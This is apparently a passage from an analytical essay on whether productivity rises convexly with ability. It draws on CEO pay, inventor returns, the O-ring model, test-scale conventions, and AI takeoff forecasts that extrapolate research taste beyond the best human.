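The 0.016 percent reflects boards' estimates of chief executives' talent, which rely on noisy signals such as past performance. Gabaix and Landier say that the true differences in talent are surely larger. Even if they were ten times as large, the best chief executive would add only 0.16 percent to the value of firm number 250 in a year.

Even a small percentage of a large firm's value is a large sum. The slides *Difference That CEOs Make* (Terviö, 2007) estimate that the 1,000 largest firms would have lost $21–25 billion in 2004, or over $20 million per firm, if all their chief executives had been only as good as the one at number 1,000. According to Gabaix and Landier, an earlier version of Terviö's work put the loss at $25–37 billion for 1999, when the same chief executives earned $5 billion in total. On these estimates, shareholders keep most of what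 scarce managerial talent produces.

The best evidence for the theory is that pay has followed firm size. Between 1980 and 2003, the value of large American firms and the pay of their chief executives both grew about sixfold, though the executives presumably did not become six times as able. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat tested the theory on later years in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*. Between 2007 and 2009, firm value fell by 17 percent and pay by 28 percent. Over the next two years, firm value rose by 19 percent and pay by 22 percent. However, the theory fits the years from 1936 to 1970 poorly, since executive pay hardly changed while companies grew.

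Critics think that executives, helped by weak boards, raise their own pay at the shareholders' expense. Gabaix and Landier found only a modest effect, with pay about 11 percent higher at firms whose governance was two standard deviations worse, though their measure of governance was rough. In their model, a few careless firms can also push up pay everywhere. If one firm in ten decides to pay twice as much as similar firms, the others have to compete, and the pay of all chief executives doubles without any change in what anyone produces. If one in ten decides to pay half as much, pay falls by only 9 percent.

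Measuring the effect of chief executives directly would avoid these problems, but it is difficult. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, explain that better firms probably attract better chief executives, and that firms often replace their chief executives when other things at the firm are changing too. Some studies that Gabaix and Landier cite do find large effects, for instance that companies do worse when a child of the founder takes over. This need not contradict the tiny differences in talent at the top, because an heir is chosen from a few relatives, whereas the 250 best-paid executives have all been through severe selection, which leaves little variation among them.

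### Chief executives' test scores

The matching theory does not specify what the scarce talent is. To see whether tested ability is a large part of it, Adams and colleagues used army data on 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom ran companies at some point between 2004 and 2010. The data included each man's cognitive test score, psychologist's interview rating and height at about age 18.

The median chief executive of a large company (at least $1.3 billion in assets) scored about 0.95 SD above the mean on the cognitive test. Only 17 percent of these executives had the highest grade, which about 4 percent of all men received. The interview rating predicted who became a chief executive better than the cognitive test did. When Adams and colleagues combined all three traits, the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5 percent.

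These men score near +1 SD, much like the top earners on the Swedish earnings plateau, and a linear relationship would again predict about that score. The top 0.1 percent of incomes starts at +3.1 SD, so a correlation of 0.3 between ability and income would put these men at about +0.9 SD.

The three traits explain only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies receive. Good combinations of these traits are also too common to be the scarce resource. More than 100 times as many Swedish managers had a better combination than the median large-company chief executive but did not become one during those seven years. Adams and colleagues conclude that good traits seem necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" seems too strong for cognitive ability alone, since half of these chief executives were outside the top 17 percent.

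Among chief executives, pay rises roughly linearly with the traits, but the traits explain little of the variation in pay. If the study measured the logarithm of pay, as is usual in such work, each equal step up in a trait goes with the same percentage increase in pay, so pay itself curves upward. Either way, abler executives also run larger firms, so the relationship reflects both what ability adds and the size of the firm.

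People with the same traits also earn different amounts in different industries. Finance professionals earned more on average than the doctors, lawyers and engineers in the study, but did not have particularly high scores.

### Inventors get a small share

People can also be paid much less than the value of what they produce. *On the Returns to Invention within Firms* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2018) combines Finnish data on incomes, companies, patents and test scores from 1988 to 2012 to measure who gains when a firm's employee invents something. Inventors received only 8 percent of the total private return. Entrepreneurs received over 44 percent, blue-collar workers about 26 percent, and white-collar workers the rest.

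AcaWiki's summary of *On the Returns to Invention Within Firms* gives the white-collar share as 21.8 percent and defines "entrepreneurs" as people who pay into the entrepreneurs' pension scheme or own more than half of the company.

We can't conclude that inventors produce twelve times what they receive. They use laboratories and colleagues that someone else pays for, and other people make and sell the product. Entrepreneurs also lose money before the patent application, so part of their share compensates them for that risk. But the private return leaves out the benefit to customers and to other firms that build on the invention.

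When inventors receive only a small share of the return, their earnings also make output look less convex than it is. Suppose an engineer earns €60,000 plus 8 percent of the return on an invention. An invention that brings in €100,000 raises her income to €68,000, and one that brings in €1 million raises it to €140,000. The second invention is worth ten times as much, but her income only about doubles. If ability had a steeply convex effect on the value of inventions, the effect on inventors' earnings would be much weaker. This is a reason to prefer the patent counts in the Finnish data to earnings, even though a patent count treats these two inventions as equal.

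### When one error spoils the product

Sometimes output itself is convex. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), by the economist Michael Kremer, presents a model of production named after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to break apart in 1986. In the model's simplest form, a product requires several tasks, a different worker does each one, and a single mistake makes the product worthless.

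If a product requires ten tasks and each worker succeeds with probability *q*, the share of good products is *q*¹⁰. When workers succeed 90 percent of the time, 35 percent of products are good. At 95 percent, the share is 60 percent, and at 100 percent every product is good. The first five-point increase in the success rate raises the share of good products by 25 percentage points, and the second raises it by 40.

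This convexity appears when the whole team improves together. If nine workers stay at 90 percent and only the tenth improves, output rises in a straight line, from 35 percent to 37 percent when the tenth worker reaches 95 percent and to 39 percent at 100 percent. Output becomes convex in an individual's ability only when good workers end up together. Kremer's model predicts that they will, because a good worker adds more to a team that makes few other mistakes. For example, if two workers succeed 90 percent of the time and two succeed 60 percent of the time, pairing like with like gives an average of 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17 good products, while mixed pairs give 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08. Firms with good staff can therefore outbid other firms for more good staff.

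After this sorting, someone at 95 percent works in a team that produces 72 percent more than a team of people at 90 percent. If each team shares its revenue equally, that person also earns 72 percent more. An economist who compared individuals would find a steep curve, but most of each person's advantage would come from their colleagues. (In Shockley's model of scientists, one person has to get past every step alone, so the convexity does belong to the individual.)

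The model applies only where mistakes are fatal and nobody catches them in time. If inspectors find and repair nine out of ten errors, success rates of 90 and 95 percent per task become 99 and 99.5 percent, and the better team produces only 5 percent more instead of 72 percent more. A surgical team or a rocket launch may fit Kremer's assumptions fairly well. Much research does not, because a researcher loses time on a failed experiment but can try again.

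### What can be inferred from pay

Pay is a good measure of output for fruit pickers who use the same tools and earn the same fixed amount per basket. Someone who picks 20 percent more earns 20 percent more. People near the top of the income distribution rarely work on such comparable terms.

Competition between employers sets some limits on what boards believe a manager is worth to their particular firms. If a firm pays one manager $5 million more than it would pay another, its board presumably believes that the first adds at least $5 million more there. A firm that declines to hire the first manager at that premium believes that the difference would be smaller in its own case. To derive a curve of output against ability from these limits, a researcher would have to remove the effect of firm size and know the managers' test scores.

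A chief executive's pay depends on what other employers can afford, as well as on the size of the executive's own firm. If large American firms are eight times the size of their German counterparts, and managers do not move between the two countries, Gabaix and Landier's model implies that an American chief executive earns four times as much as an equally talented German at a firm of the same size. Their comparison of 17 countries suggests a smaller gap, with the American earning a little over twice as much. Neither gap comes from a difference in what the two executives produce.

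### When a ten percent edge decides a contest

Some rewards depend only on who wins. A common way to model a contest between A and B, whose strengths are *a* and *b*, is to let A's chance of winning be

*a*ᵏ / (*a*ᵏ + *b*ᵏ)

The exponent *k* sets how much strength counts compared with luck. Suppose A produces 110 units of work, B produces 100, and the winner gets €1 million.

| *k* | A's chance of winning | A's average prize | B's average prize |
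|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | €524,000 | €476,000 |
| 10 | 72% | €722,000 | €278,000 |
| 50 | 99% | €992,000 | €8,000 |

A's output is 10 percent higher than B's in every row, but the ratio of A's average prize to B's rises from 1.1 at *k* = 1 to about 2.6 at *k* = 10 and more than 100 at *k* = 50. A historian who knew only who had won the prizes could easily conclude that A was far better than everyone else.

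A small edge is decisive when luck has little influence on the result, either because the contest measures strength precisely, as a sprint does, or because it has many rounds and luck averages out, as in a long chess match. But an edge that is decisive against one rival may count for little against many. Against 99 opponents as strong as B, A wins less than 3 percent of the time at *k* = 10, and 54 percent of the time even at *k* = 50.

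A win matters more afterwards if the loser cannrecover. A shop that loses a customer today can win them back tomorrow. But a company that files for a patent a week before its rival may be able to keep that rival out of the market for up to 20 years, even though the public gets the invention only a week sooner.

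## How the choice of test scale changes the curve

Like pay, the scale on which psychologists measure ability can make output look more convex in ability than it is. To call a curve convex, we need to know which steps in ability are equal, and equal steps in test scores are equal steps in ability only by convention.

### How testers space the scores

Testers convert raw scores into IQs so that the IQs follow a normal curve, as Macmillan's *Standardized scoring of Wechsler IQ tests* explains. In effect, they assign IQs by rank, so someone who outscores 97.7 percent of people gets an IQ of 130 and someone who outscores 99.87 percent gets 145.

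Suppose two people at +2 and +3 SD answer 50 and 53 of 60 questions correctly. If the testers replaced some easy questions with hard ones, the two might answer 41 and 49 correctly. The gap in raw scores would grow from 3 points to 8, but if both people kept their ranks, the gap in IQ would still be 15 points. The step from +2 to +3 SD therefore measures how much rarer the second person's score is, not how much more able that person is.

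Some psychologists reply that ability itself follows a normal curve, so scores that follow one have the right spacing. *Meaning by Norm?* objects that this is circular. The scores follow a normal curve only because the testers made them do so.

The dispute is about whether IQ is an ordinal scale, which only ranks people, or an interval scale. On an interval scale, equal differences in score also represent equal differences in what is measured, as with degrees Celsius. According to *Absolutely Zero Evidence* (2018), we can replace the values on an ordinal scale with their logarithms and lose nothing, because the order stays the same. On an interval scale, only linear changes preserve the meaning, such as converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. Taking logarithms can change whether a curve is convex, which a linear change can't do, so the question of convexity has a definite answer only if ability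 has an interval scale.

### Why any rising curve can be made straight

Let *g*(*s*) be the average output of people with ability score *s*, and suppose that *g* is positive and strictly increasing.

1. Give everyone a new score, *t* = *g*(*s*). Each person's new score is the average output of people with their old score.
2. Because *g* always rises, anyone who had a higher old score has a higher new one, so the order stays the same.
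3. People who shared an old score share a new one, so the groups and their average outputs haven't changed. The average output of people with new score *t* is therefore *t*, which is a straight line.

Other new scores also keep everyone in order but give curves of different shapes. If *t* is the logarithm of *g*(*s*), average output is e^*t*, which is convex. If *t* is the square of *g*(*s*), average output is the square root of *t*, which is concave. So if a test only ranks people, the shape of a rising curve depends on which score is chosen.

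The proof works only if the curve always rises. If output were flat or falling over some range, step 1 would give people with different old scores the same new score or reverse their order.

### One set of numbers on three scales

The table shows a hypothetical example in which each additional SD of ability multiplies output by about 1.55. It gives the same people's ability in SDs, in percentiles and by rarity, which is the average number of people we would have to test to find one at that level or above.

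| Ability score | Percentile | One person in | Output | Added per SD | Added per percentile | Added per tenfold rise in rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 SD | 50 | 2 | 1.00 | | | |
| +1 SD | 84 | 6 | 1.55 | 0.55 | 0.016 | 1.1 |
| +2 SD | 97.7 | 44 | 2.39 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| +3 SD | 99.87 | 741 | 3.70 | 1.31 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| +4 SD | 99.997 | 31,600 | 5.72 | 2.02 | 15 | 1.2 |

The curve is exponential when ability is measured in SDs. It is almost flat for most of its length when plotted against percentiles, then rises sharply, and the last stretch is nearly a thousand times as steep as the first. It is close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of rarity, because each tenfold rise in rarity adds 1.0 to 1.2 units.

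None of these scales is wrong. An employer deciding how many applicants to test might well prefer rarity, because each tenfold increase in the number tested raises the best applicant's output by about one unit. Some forecasters of AI progress place researchers by SDs and others by rank, which affects how steep the curve looks from the same evidence.

The line is nearly straight on the rarity scale only because of the growth rate in this example. If output instead grew by 20 percent per SD from a base of 100, successive tenfold rises in rarity would add 40, 28, 23 and 21 units. That curve is convex on the SD scale but concave on the rarity scale. If output doubled with each SD, the curve would be convex on both scales.

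### Test-score gaps that depend on the scale

The choice of scale has changed the conclusions of research. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (Bond and Lang, 2013) examines earlier findings that the gap in reading scores between Black and white American children widens in the first years of school.

In a 2012 draft, Bond and Lang illustrate the problem with four skill levels, *a* to *d*. One group has a child at *a* and a child at *c*, and another has a child at *b* and a child at *c*. If we number the levels 0 to 3, the groups' averages differ by about 0.6 SD. If we treat *a* and *b* as almost equal, the difference disappears. If we treat *b* and *c* as almost equal, it rises to 1.15 SD. A year later, every child has moved up one level. Depending on the spacing between levels, the gap has stayed the same, grown from 0 to 1.15 SD or shrunk from 1.15 SD to 0.

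They then looked for the order-preserving scales that made the real gap in two national surveys grow the least and the most. They also looked for the scale on which an early test best predicted a later one. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations.

| Survey and school year | Original scale | Least growth | Most growth | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children of the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, kindergarten | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
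| The same survey, third grade | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Early Childhood Longitudinal Study, kindergarten | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| The same study, third grade | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

In the first survey, the gap more than doubles on the original scale and nearly vanishes on another. The most extreme scales are odd, because long runs of scores are nearly equal on them and then there is a jump. Such a jump is not absurd for a reading test, though, since a few points may understate the difference between a child who can recognise words and one who understands a passage.

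The best-predicting scale is more worrying because it is only a mild change. It raised the correlation between a vocabulary test at age three and the reading test in kindergarten from 0.32 to 0.35, yet it turned a widening gap into a slightly narrowing one. However, about 18 percent of the third-graders scored above every child in kindergarten, so the kindergarten data could not determine how to space their scores.

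Bond and Lang say that many findings will survive a change of scale and many will not. Convexity is more sensitive to the choice of scale than the gaps they studied. If one group does better at every level of the test, its average is higher on every order-preserving scale, so at least the direction of the gap stays the same. The curvature of a rising curve, however, can change from one order-preserving scale to another.

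Researchers who evaluate teachers by their pupils' progress face the same difficulty. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, explains that in their models, a rise in score from 15 to 20 must represent as much learning as a rise from 25 to 30. Otherwise their conclusions depend on arbitrary scaling decisions.

### Scales built from the test questions

One remedy is to derive ability from a model of how people answer individual questions. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a person with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

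1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

More complex versions allow for guessing and for differences in how sharply questions distinguish between people. In the Rasch model, each extra unit of θ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, or about 2.7, on any question. Some researchers therefore regard θ as an interval scale.

But we can write the same model another way. Let *w* be e^θ and *d* be e^*b*. The probability of a correct answer is then

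*w* / (*w* + *d*)

Three people with θ of 0, 1 and 2 are equally spaced on the first scale. On the second scale, where *w* = e^θ, their values are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the second gap is 2.7 times the first. Both versions predict the same answers, so we can't use test answers to determine which spacing is right. If output is proportional to e^θ, it rises exponentially on the first scale and in a straight line on the second. The second scale's unit also means the same for every question, since doubling *w* always doubles the odds of a correct answer.

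Bond and Lang credit the general argument to Frederic Lord, a founder of these models. He showed that any order-preserving change to the ability scale fits the data equally well if the formula changes to match. In *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, Lord (1974) also gave a practical reason to change the scale. In six data sets, harder questions tended to distinguish more sharply between people, which he considered unpleasant, and he could remove the pattern by transforming the scale. That may be a good reason to choose a scale, but it doesn't show that the scale's units are equal amounts of ability.

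### Scores anchored to earnings or education

Another remedy, called anchoring, is to define the size of a step in ability by its effect on something that matters in adult life, such as earnings. If people with three successive test scores earn €30,000, €36,000 and €43,200 on average, the first step is worth €6,000 and the second €7,200, so the second counts as 1.2 times as large.

Bond and Lang call this a valid external reference but not a complete solution, because anchoring to the logarithm of wages gives a different scale. Both steps in the example are 20 percent rises, so they would count as equal on the log scale. Bond and Lang say the choice between wages and log wages is essentially a judgement about welfare, namely whether an extra €6,000 matters as much to someone on €36,000 as to someone on €30,000.

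Anchoring has a more serious flaw when we want to know the shape of the curve. If we stretch the scale until average earnings rise in a straight line, a chart of earnings against the new scores will show a straight line whatever the original data looked like. If we anchor to log earnings, the chart will show an exponential curve. Terviö's anchored scores largely avoid this because he used earnings to weight the parts of the Finnish test and did not stretch the resulting scale. Scores anchored to earnings can still help us study a different outcome, such as patents.

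Measurement error in the test also distorts the results. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (2013), Bond and Lang anchored children's scores to the education they eventually completed. The gap between Black and white children grew rapidly in the early school years, as it does on ordinary scales. But a noisy test predicts adult education poorly, so anchored scores bunch together and understate the gap. After Bond and Lang corrected for this, the gap was large and roughly constant.

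Penney (2017) proposed a way of standardising test scores that gives the same result whichever order-preserving scale the test started on. He argues that the standardised scores have interval properties under fairly weak assumptions. Getting the same result from any starting scale is the easier part, since fitting ranks to a normal curve also does this. It ensures that two researchers with the same ranking will draw the same curve, but whether equal steps in score are equal steps in ability still depends on the assumptions.

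### Time and errors

Measuring time requires no such convention. Jensen (2011), in *The theory of intelligence and its measurement*, recommended measuring how long people take to do simple mental tasks, because time provides an absolute scale with a true zero. The only change such a scale allows is a change of unit, such as from seconds to milliseconds.

Measuring reaction time in seconds settles the units of time but not the units of ability. Suppose three people take 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 seconds to react, and their output at work is 100, 125 and 150 units. Output rises in a straight line as reaction time falls. But their speeds are 2, 2.5 and 3.3 reactions per second, so the second step in speed is larger than the first but adds the same 25 units, which makes the curve concave when output is plotted against speed. Seconds and reactions per second are both natural units, and we can't tell from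 the data which one to call ability.

Error rates raise the same problem. If an error rate falls from 10 percent to 5 percent and then to 2.5 percent, the second drop is half as large as the first in percentage points but equally large as a ratio. These measures are most useful when we care about the task itself. For example, we can study how a typist's output depends on her error rate without considering her ability.

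### Whether test scores are close enough to equal steps

In *Measurement and IQ Score Properties* (2025), the psychologist Russell Warne defends the ordinary IQ scale, saying that its scores function as interval data, so the 10 points between 80 and 90 are the same difference in intelligence as the 10 points between 110 and 120. He accepts that ratios of scores make no sense, so a person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70. Warne is chief scientist at a company that sells an IQ test. He gives no argument for the interval claim but cites a 1998 book by Jensen, who wrote in 2011 that IQ scores are only ordinal.

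One better argument that ability is normally distributed is that it is the sum of many small genetic and environmental influences, and such sums tend to follow a normal curve when the influences are independent. But if the influences multiply, as in Shockley's model of scientists, the result is log-normal. A ranking of people by ability is equally consistent with both distributions.

Older IQ tests make the normal scale look less arbitrary. Before testers fitted scores to a normal curve, they divided a child's mental age (the age at which the average child does as well) by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. In the group used to standardise the 1937 Stanford–Binet test, 31 percent scored at least 110, 13 percent at least 120, 4.4 percent at least 130, 1.3 percent at least 140 and 0.2 percent at least 150. On a normal curve, each ten-point step between those scores corresponds to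 0.5 to 0.65 SD, and the steps do not consistently grow or shrink. The two methods therefore gave nearly the same spacing, though a year of mental age is not obviously a constant amount of ability either.

The practical argument that the choice of scale hardly affects most research holds for correlations. If we rescale normally distributed scores so that a curve on which output grows 20 percent per SD becomes a straight line, the new scores correlate with the old ones at 0.99. Even for growth of 55 percent per SD, the correlation is 0.95. A psychologist who wants to predict job performance can therefore use either scale.

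But the argument fails for convexity, because in the same figures a change of scale that has no noticeable effect on a correlation is enough to remove the curve completely. The psychologist Robert Thorndike made a similar distinction in 1966, in a passage that Bond and Lang quote. He thought unequal units do little harm in rough studies of relationships but matter much more for something as fragile as a change in scores.

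A convex curve can be made straight by assuming that the steps between SDs represent unequal amounts of ability. If output grows by 20 percent per SD, the step from +2 to +3 SD would have to be 1.44 times as large as the step from 0 to +1. Nobody knows the units of ability well enough to rule that out, so convexity this mild is mostly a matter of convention. If average output were instead 100, 120, 207 and 516 at 0, +1, +2 and +3 SD, the last step would have to be more than 15 times as large as the first. That is still possible on an ordinal scale, but it is much harder to believe.

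### Which findings survive a change of scale

The ratio of output between two groups survives if we identify the groups by rank. An example is the sevenfold difference in patents between Finnish men with top and middling visuospatial scores. Stretching the scale moves the two groups closer together or further apart, but it doesn't change who is in them or how many patents they have. (Output does need a meaningful unit of its own, which patents have and supervisors' ratings may not.)

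The choice of scale also doesn't affect whether the curve ever flattens or turns down. If people above some score produce no more than people just below it, that remains true on every scale that keeps them in the same order. Changing to another such scale therefore doesn't weaken the evidence against the good-enough hypothesis. The dip in the chance of becoming a lawyer among the highest-scoring Finnish men would also remain, though the estimates are imprecise.

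The spacing of scores also doesn't explain why the Swedish and Finnish results on top earners conflict. The conflict also appears in the share of men with the highest test grade, which doesn't depend on how far that grade is from the next.

If two outcomes are measured against the same test, we can also compare their curvature without relying on the test's scale. We plot one outcome against the other, with one point for each level of ability. If the resulting curve is convex, the outcome on the vertical axis is more convex than the other on every ability scale. Among the Swedish men whom Bastani and colleagues studied, the coefficient for log capital income was about three times that for log labour earnings. If each outcome rises by a constant percentage per point of ability, capital income is roughly proportional to the cube of labour earnings, so it is still strongly convex on a scale that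 makes labour earnings a straight line.

This comparison doesn't work across two different measures, such as the cognitive score and the interview rating that Lindqvist and Vestman used. Each measure has its own spacing between scores, and by changing that spacing we could straighten the convex cognitive curve or bend the linear interview curve without changing any man's rank on either measure. To get a result that doesn't depend on the scale, a researcher could compare wages with another outcome on the same cognitive test, or report the average wage in each grade.

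## How AI forecasts extend the human curve beyond the best researcher

Nobody has data on researchers better than the best human, so forecasters have to extend the human curve to predict what a better AI could do. They estimate how much more the best researcher at an AI company achieves than the median one, and use that gap as a unit for measuring performance above the best researcher's. They acknowledge that most of their numbers are guesses by a few people.

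### Doubling the gap between median and best

In April 2025 the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published *AI 2027* with several co-authors. In this scenario, AI systems automate coding, then take over AI research, and surpass humans at every cognitive task within about a year. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explained why they expected such fast progress. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that this forecast mainly explained the team's reasoning, and that they did not copy its results exactly into the scenario.

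For each of the forecast's four milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how much faster AI software would improve than if humans did the research without AI.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed of software progress (humans alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best coder's job, but faster and cheaply | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best AI researcher's job, but faster and cheaply | 25 |
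| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 |

The scale for these forecasts comes from a small survey. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company, one where everyone is as good as the company's best person and one where everyone is as good as its median person. The median of eight answers was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first version. For research taste alone, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, the figure was 3.25.

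The survey question is about replacing the whole staff at once, so it does not measure what one brilliant person adds to an ordinary team. The two cases differ greatly in Kremer's model of production. But replacing everyone is the relevant case for AI, because a company can run thousands of copies of its best model.

Differences in skill account for only a small part of the 25-fold speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland started with researchers who work 30 times as fast, but estimated a speed-up of only 7 because these researchers share the same computers for their experiments. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies this by 3, and making everyone as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. (Going from all-median to all-best researchers would multiply it by 6.25, but they assumed a real company is already halfway there, so they took the square root.) They roughly halved the product,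 about 52, because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. Multiplying separate guesses for each kind of improvement instead gave 417, which felt too high to them.

The step from 25 to 250 depends entirely on the gap between the median and the best human researcher. A superintelligent researcher is defined as twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median on a logarithmic scale, which means multiplying by the same ratio twice. If the best human's research taste is 3.25 times as good as the median's, the AI's is 3.25 × 3.25, or about 10, times as good as the best human's, and 10 × 25 is 250. For artificial superintelligence, the forecasters estimated another 1.25 tenfold jumps, which would multiply progress by 18, but they reduced that to 8 because they expected returns to diminish.

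The result depends heavily on measuring the gap between researchers in logarithms. If the median researcher produces 1 unit and the best produces 3.25, the gap in ordinary units is 2.25. An AI twice that far above the best would produce 7.75 units, only 2.4 times as much as the best human, and the multiplier would be 60 instead of 250.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also used the gap between the median and best researcher to estimate how long AI would take to advance two more gaps of that size beyond the best. They assumed that ten years of human research would produce an AI as good as the median researcher, and that five more would produce one as good as the best. Those five years increase the total research by half. If each further gap also requires a total half again as large, the total rises from 15 years to 22.5 and then to about 34. Humans alone would therefore need another 19 years, but AI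 systems that work 25 to 250 times as fast would need about four months.

They give several reasons to expect the curve to continue above the best human. AI companies pay their top researchers far more than the rest, and research taste seems to vary more and more towards the top, with no sign of levelling off. They suggest that if there were a thousand Earths, one might have a researcher with ten times the taste of our best, but they call this "highly speculative".

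### Research taste in standard deviations

Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, replaced this forecast with its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. In the new model, a company's research effort is its taste multiplied by the rate at which it can run experiments, so a company with twice the taste gets twice as much from the same experiments. Coding skill and computing power affect only the experiment rate.

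The model gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3 SD higher, a taste of 3.7. It assumes that taste rises by a constant percentage per SD, so at *s* SDs above the median it is

taste = 3.7^(*s*/3)

or about 1.55 times as much for each SD. The table compares this curve with a straight line through the same two points.

| SDs above the median researcher | 0 | +1.5 | +3 | +6 | +9 |
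|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste, constant-percentage curve | 1 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 13.7 | 51 |
| Taste, straight line | 1 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 9.1 |

The two curves never differ by much more than a fifth between the median and the best researcher, but at +9 SD they differ by a factor of more than five. The superintelligent researcher is at roughly +9 SD in the new model, which now defines it as twice as far above the best human, in SDs, as the best human is above the median. The model also caps taste, so its actual curve rises more slowly than the formula and ends up below 51.

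The evidence that taste rises by a constant percentage per SD within the human range is a survey of 12 people. From their answers, the forecasters calculated how much taste rises per SD between the 90th percentile and the top, and divided that by the rise per SD between the median and the top. This ratio would be 1 on a constant-percentage curve and between about 0.7 and 0.9 on a straight line, depending on whether the slopes are logarithms or growth factors. The median result was 1.01 if the best researcher is the best of 1,000 and 0.95 if the best of 100. The answers fit a constant-percentage curve better than a straight line, but they are impressions of colleagues whose output nobody measured.

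These SDs measure taste, not tested ability, so we can't compare the 3.7 directly with results from cognitive tests. If test scores correlated at 0.5 with the logarithm of taste, people who scored 3 SD above the average researcher on the test would average only 1.9 times as much taste as people with average scores. As with test scores, the spacing of the SDs is a convention. To place an AI on the scale, AI Futures Project imagines drawing an unlimited number of researchers from the same source, such as parallel Earths, finds the percentile the AI would reach among them, and converts it to SDs on a normal curve.

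The model averages taste over the company's researchers, and each AI replaces the humans it is better than. At first, AIs replace only the weakest researchers, so the average rises slowly. Averaging probably understates the influence of the best researchers, because they also choose directions for everyone else.

METR, which measures what AI systems can do, does not distinguish taste from software engineering in its forecast *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The model is meant to predict when AI research becomes automated, not what happens afterwards. METR says progress could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

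### Two rulers for a tenfold rise in compute

The taste curve relates ability to output. To forecast an AI's output, we also need to know how fast its ability rises. Ryan Greenblatt estimates this in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which measures progress in "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm achieves what would otherwise have taken ten times as much computing power, effective compute has risen tenfold.

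Greenblatt gives two estimates of how much more capable a tenfold rise makes an AI, assuming that part of the gain goes into running more and faster copies. The first is a 20-fold improvement in rank, like going from the 2,000th-best engineer to the 100th-best. An AI that already ranks first would become as good as the best engineer from 20 Earths, and after another tenfold rise, from 400. The second estimate is a gain of 1.2 standard deviations within the profession.

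The two scales agree for someone at about the top 6 percent. Above that point they diverge because, as with test scores, each further tenfold increase in rarity adds fewer SDs than the last.

Greenblatt expects about six tenfold increases in the first year after AI fully automates AI research, if companies go as fast as they can. The table shows the result for an AI that starts out as about the 100th best in a profession of 2 million people.

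| | Rank ruler | SD ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per tenfold rise | 20-fold in rank | 1.2 SD |
| Gain after six rises | 64-million-fold in rank | 7.2 SD |
| Final position in SDs above the median | +7 | +11 |
| The AI matches the best person out of | about a million Earths | more than 10²¹ Earths |

The best human in such a profession is at about +5 SD. The AI ends up about 2 SD above that person on the first ruler and 6 SD above on the second. If each SD multiplied output by 1.55, as in the taste model, the AI would produce about 2.5 times as much as that person on the first ruler and about 15 times as much on the second. The choice of ruler therefore matters as much as the shape of the output curve.

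Greenblatt prefers the SD ruler because he thinks the rank ruler predicts too little progress beyond the best humans. His figure of about 1 SD per tenfold rise in effective compute comes mainly from AI systems' scores on human tests. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 SD on the LSAT, a law school admission test, and by 1.0 and 1.4 SD on the two parts of the GRE, a graduate school admission test, but by only 0.5 SD on the SAT. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's later models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each gained about 1 SD on competitive programming and on a mathematics contest, and he thinks each had about ten times the compute of the one before.

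The game of Go gives a reason to doubt the rank ruler far above the human range. Greenblatt guesses that the best Go program we could now build has 1,000 to 100 million times the effective compute needed to beat the best human, and that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. On the rank ruler, getting that far would take a 10-million-fold increase in effective compute. He thinks the rank ruler may still be more accurate near the top of the human range, because AI systems have taken longer to cross that range than the SD ruler suggests.

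Greenblatt's evidence is about exams and games, but the taste model uses SDs of research taste. An AI that gains 1 SD relative to LSAT takers may not gain 1 SD relative to AI researchers. Greenblatt acknowledges that mixing SDs from different populations makes his estimate messy. Other comparisons give higher figures, such as 2 to 6 SD per tenfold rise, based on the relationship between brain size and IQ.

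He also describes a method that uses neither ruler. Suppose AI takes two years, at the normal pace of progress, to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers. If automation then produces five normal years of progress in one year, the AI advances by another two and a half gaps of that size. At 3 SD per gap, it gains 7.5 SD, close to the 7.2 in the table. The two years are only an example, but a company that automates its research will be able to look up the real figure.

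### Chaining a fixed speed-up

Tom Davidson, who built an earlier economic model of AI takeoff, points out that one genius may be worth more than any number of average researchers, so he can't say how many of them would equal the genius. He can instead compare people who are close in ability and repeat the comparison many times.

In Davidson's example, a researcher who is one SD better is worth three ordinary ones, and tripling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5. He then assumes that every further SD multiplies the speed by another 1.5. Three SDs give a factor of 3.4, close to the 3.25 and 3.7 in the taste estimates, and nine SDs give 38. In the model, the AI at +9 SD counts as 3⁹, or nearly 20,000, parallel researchers.

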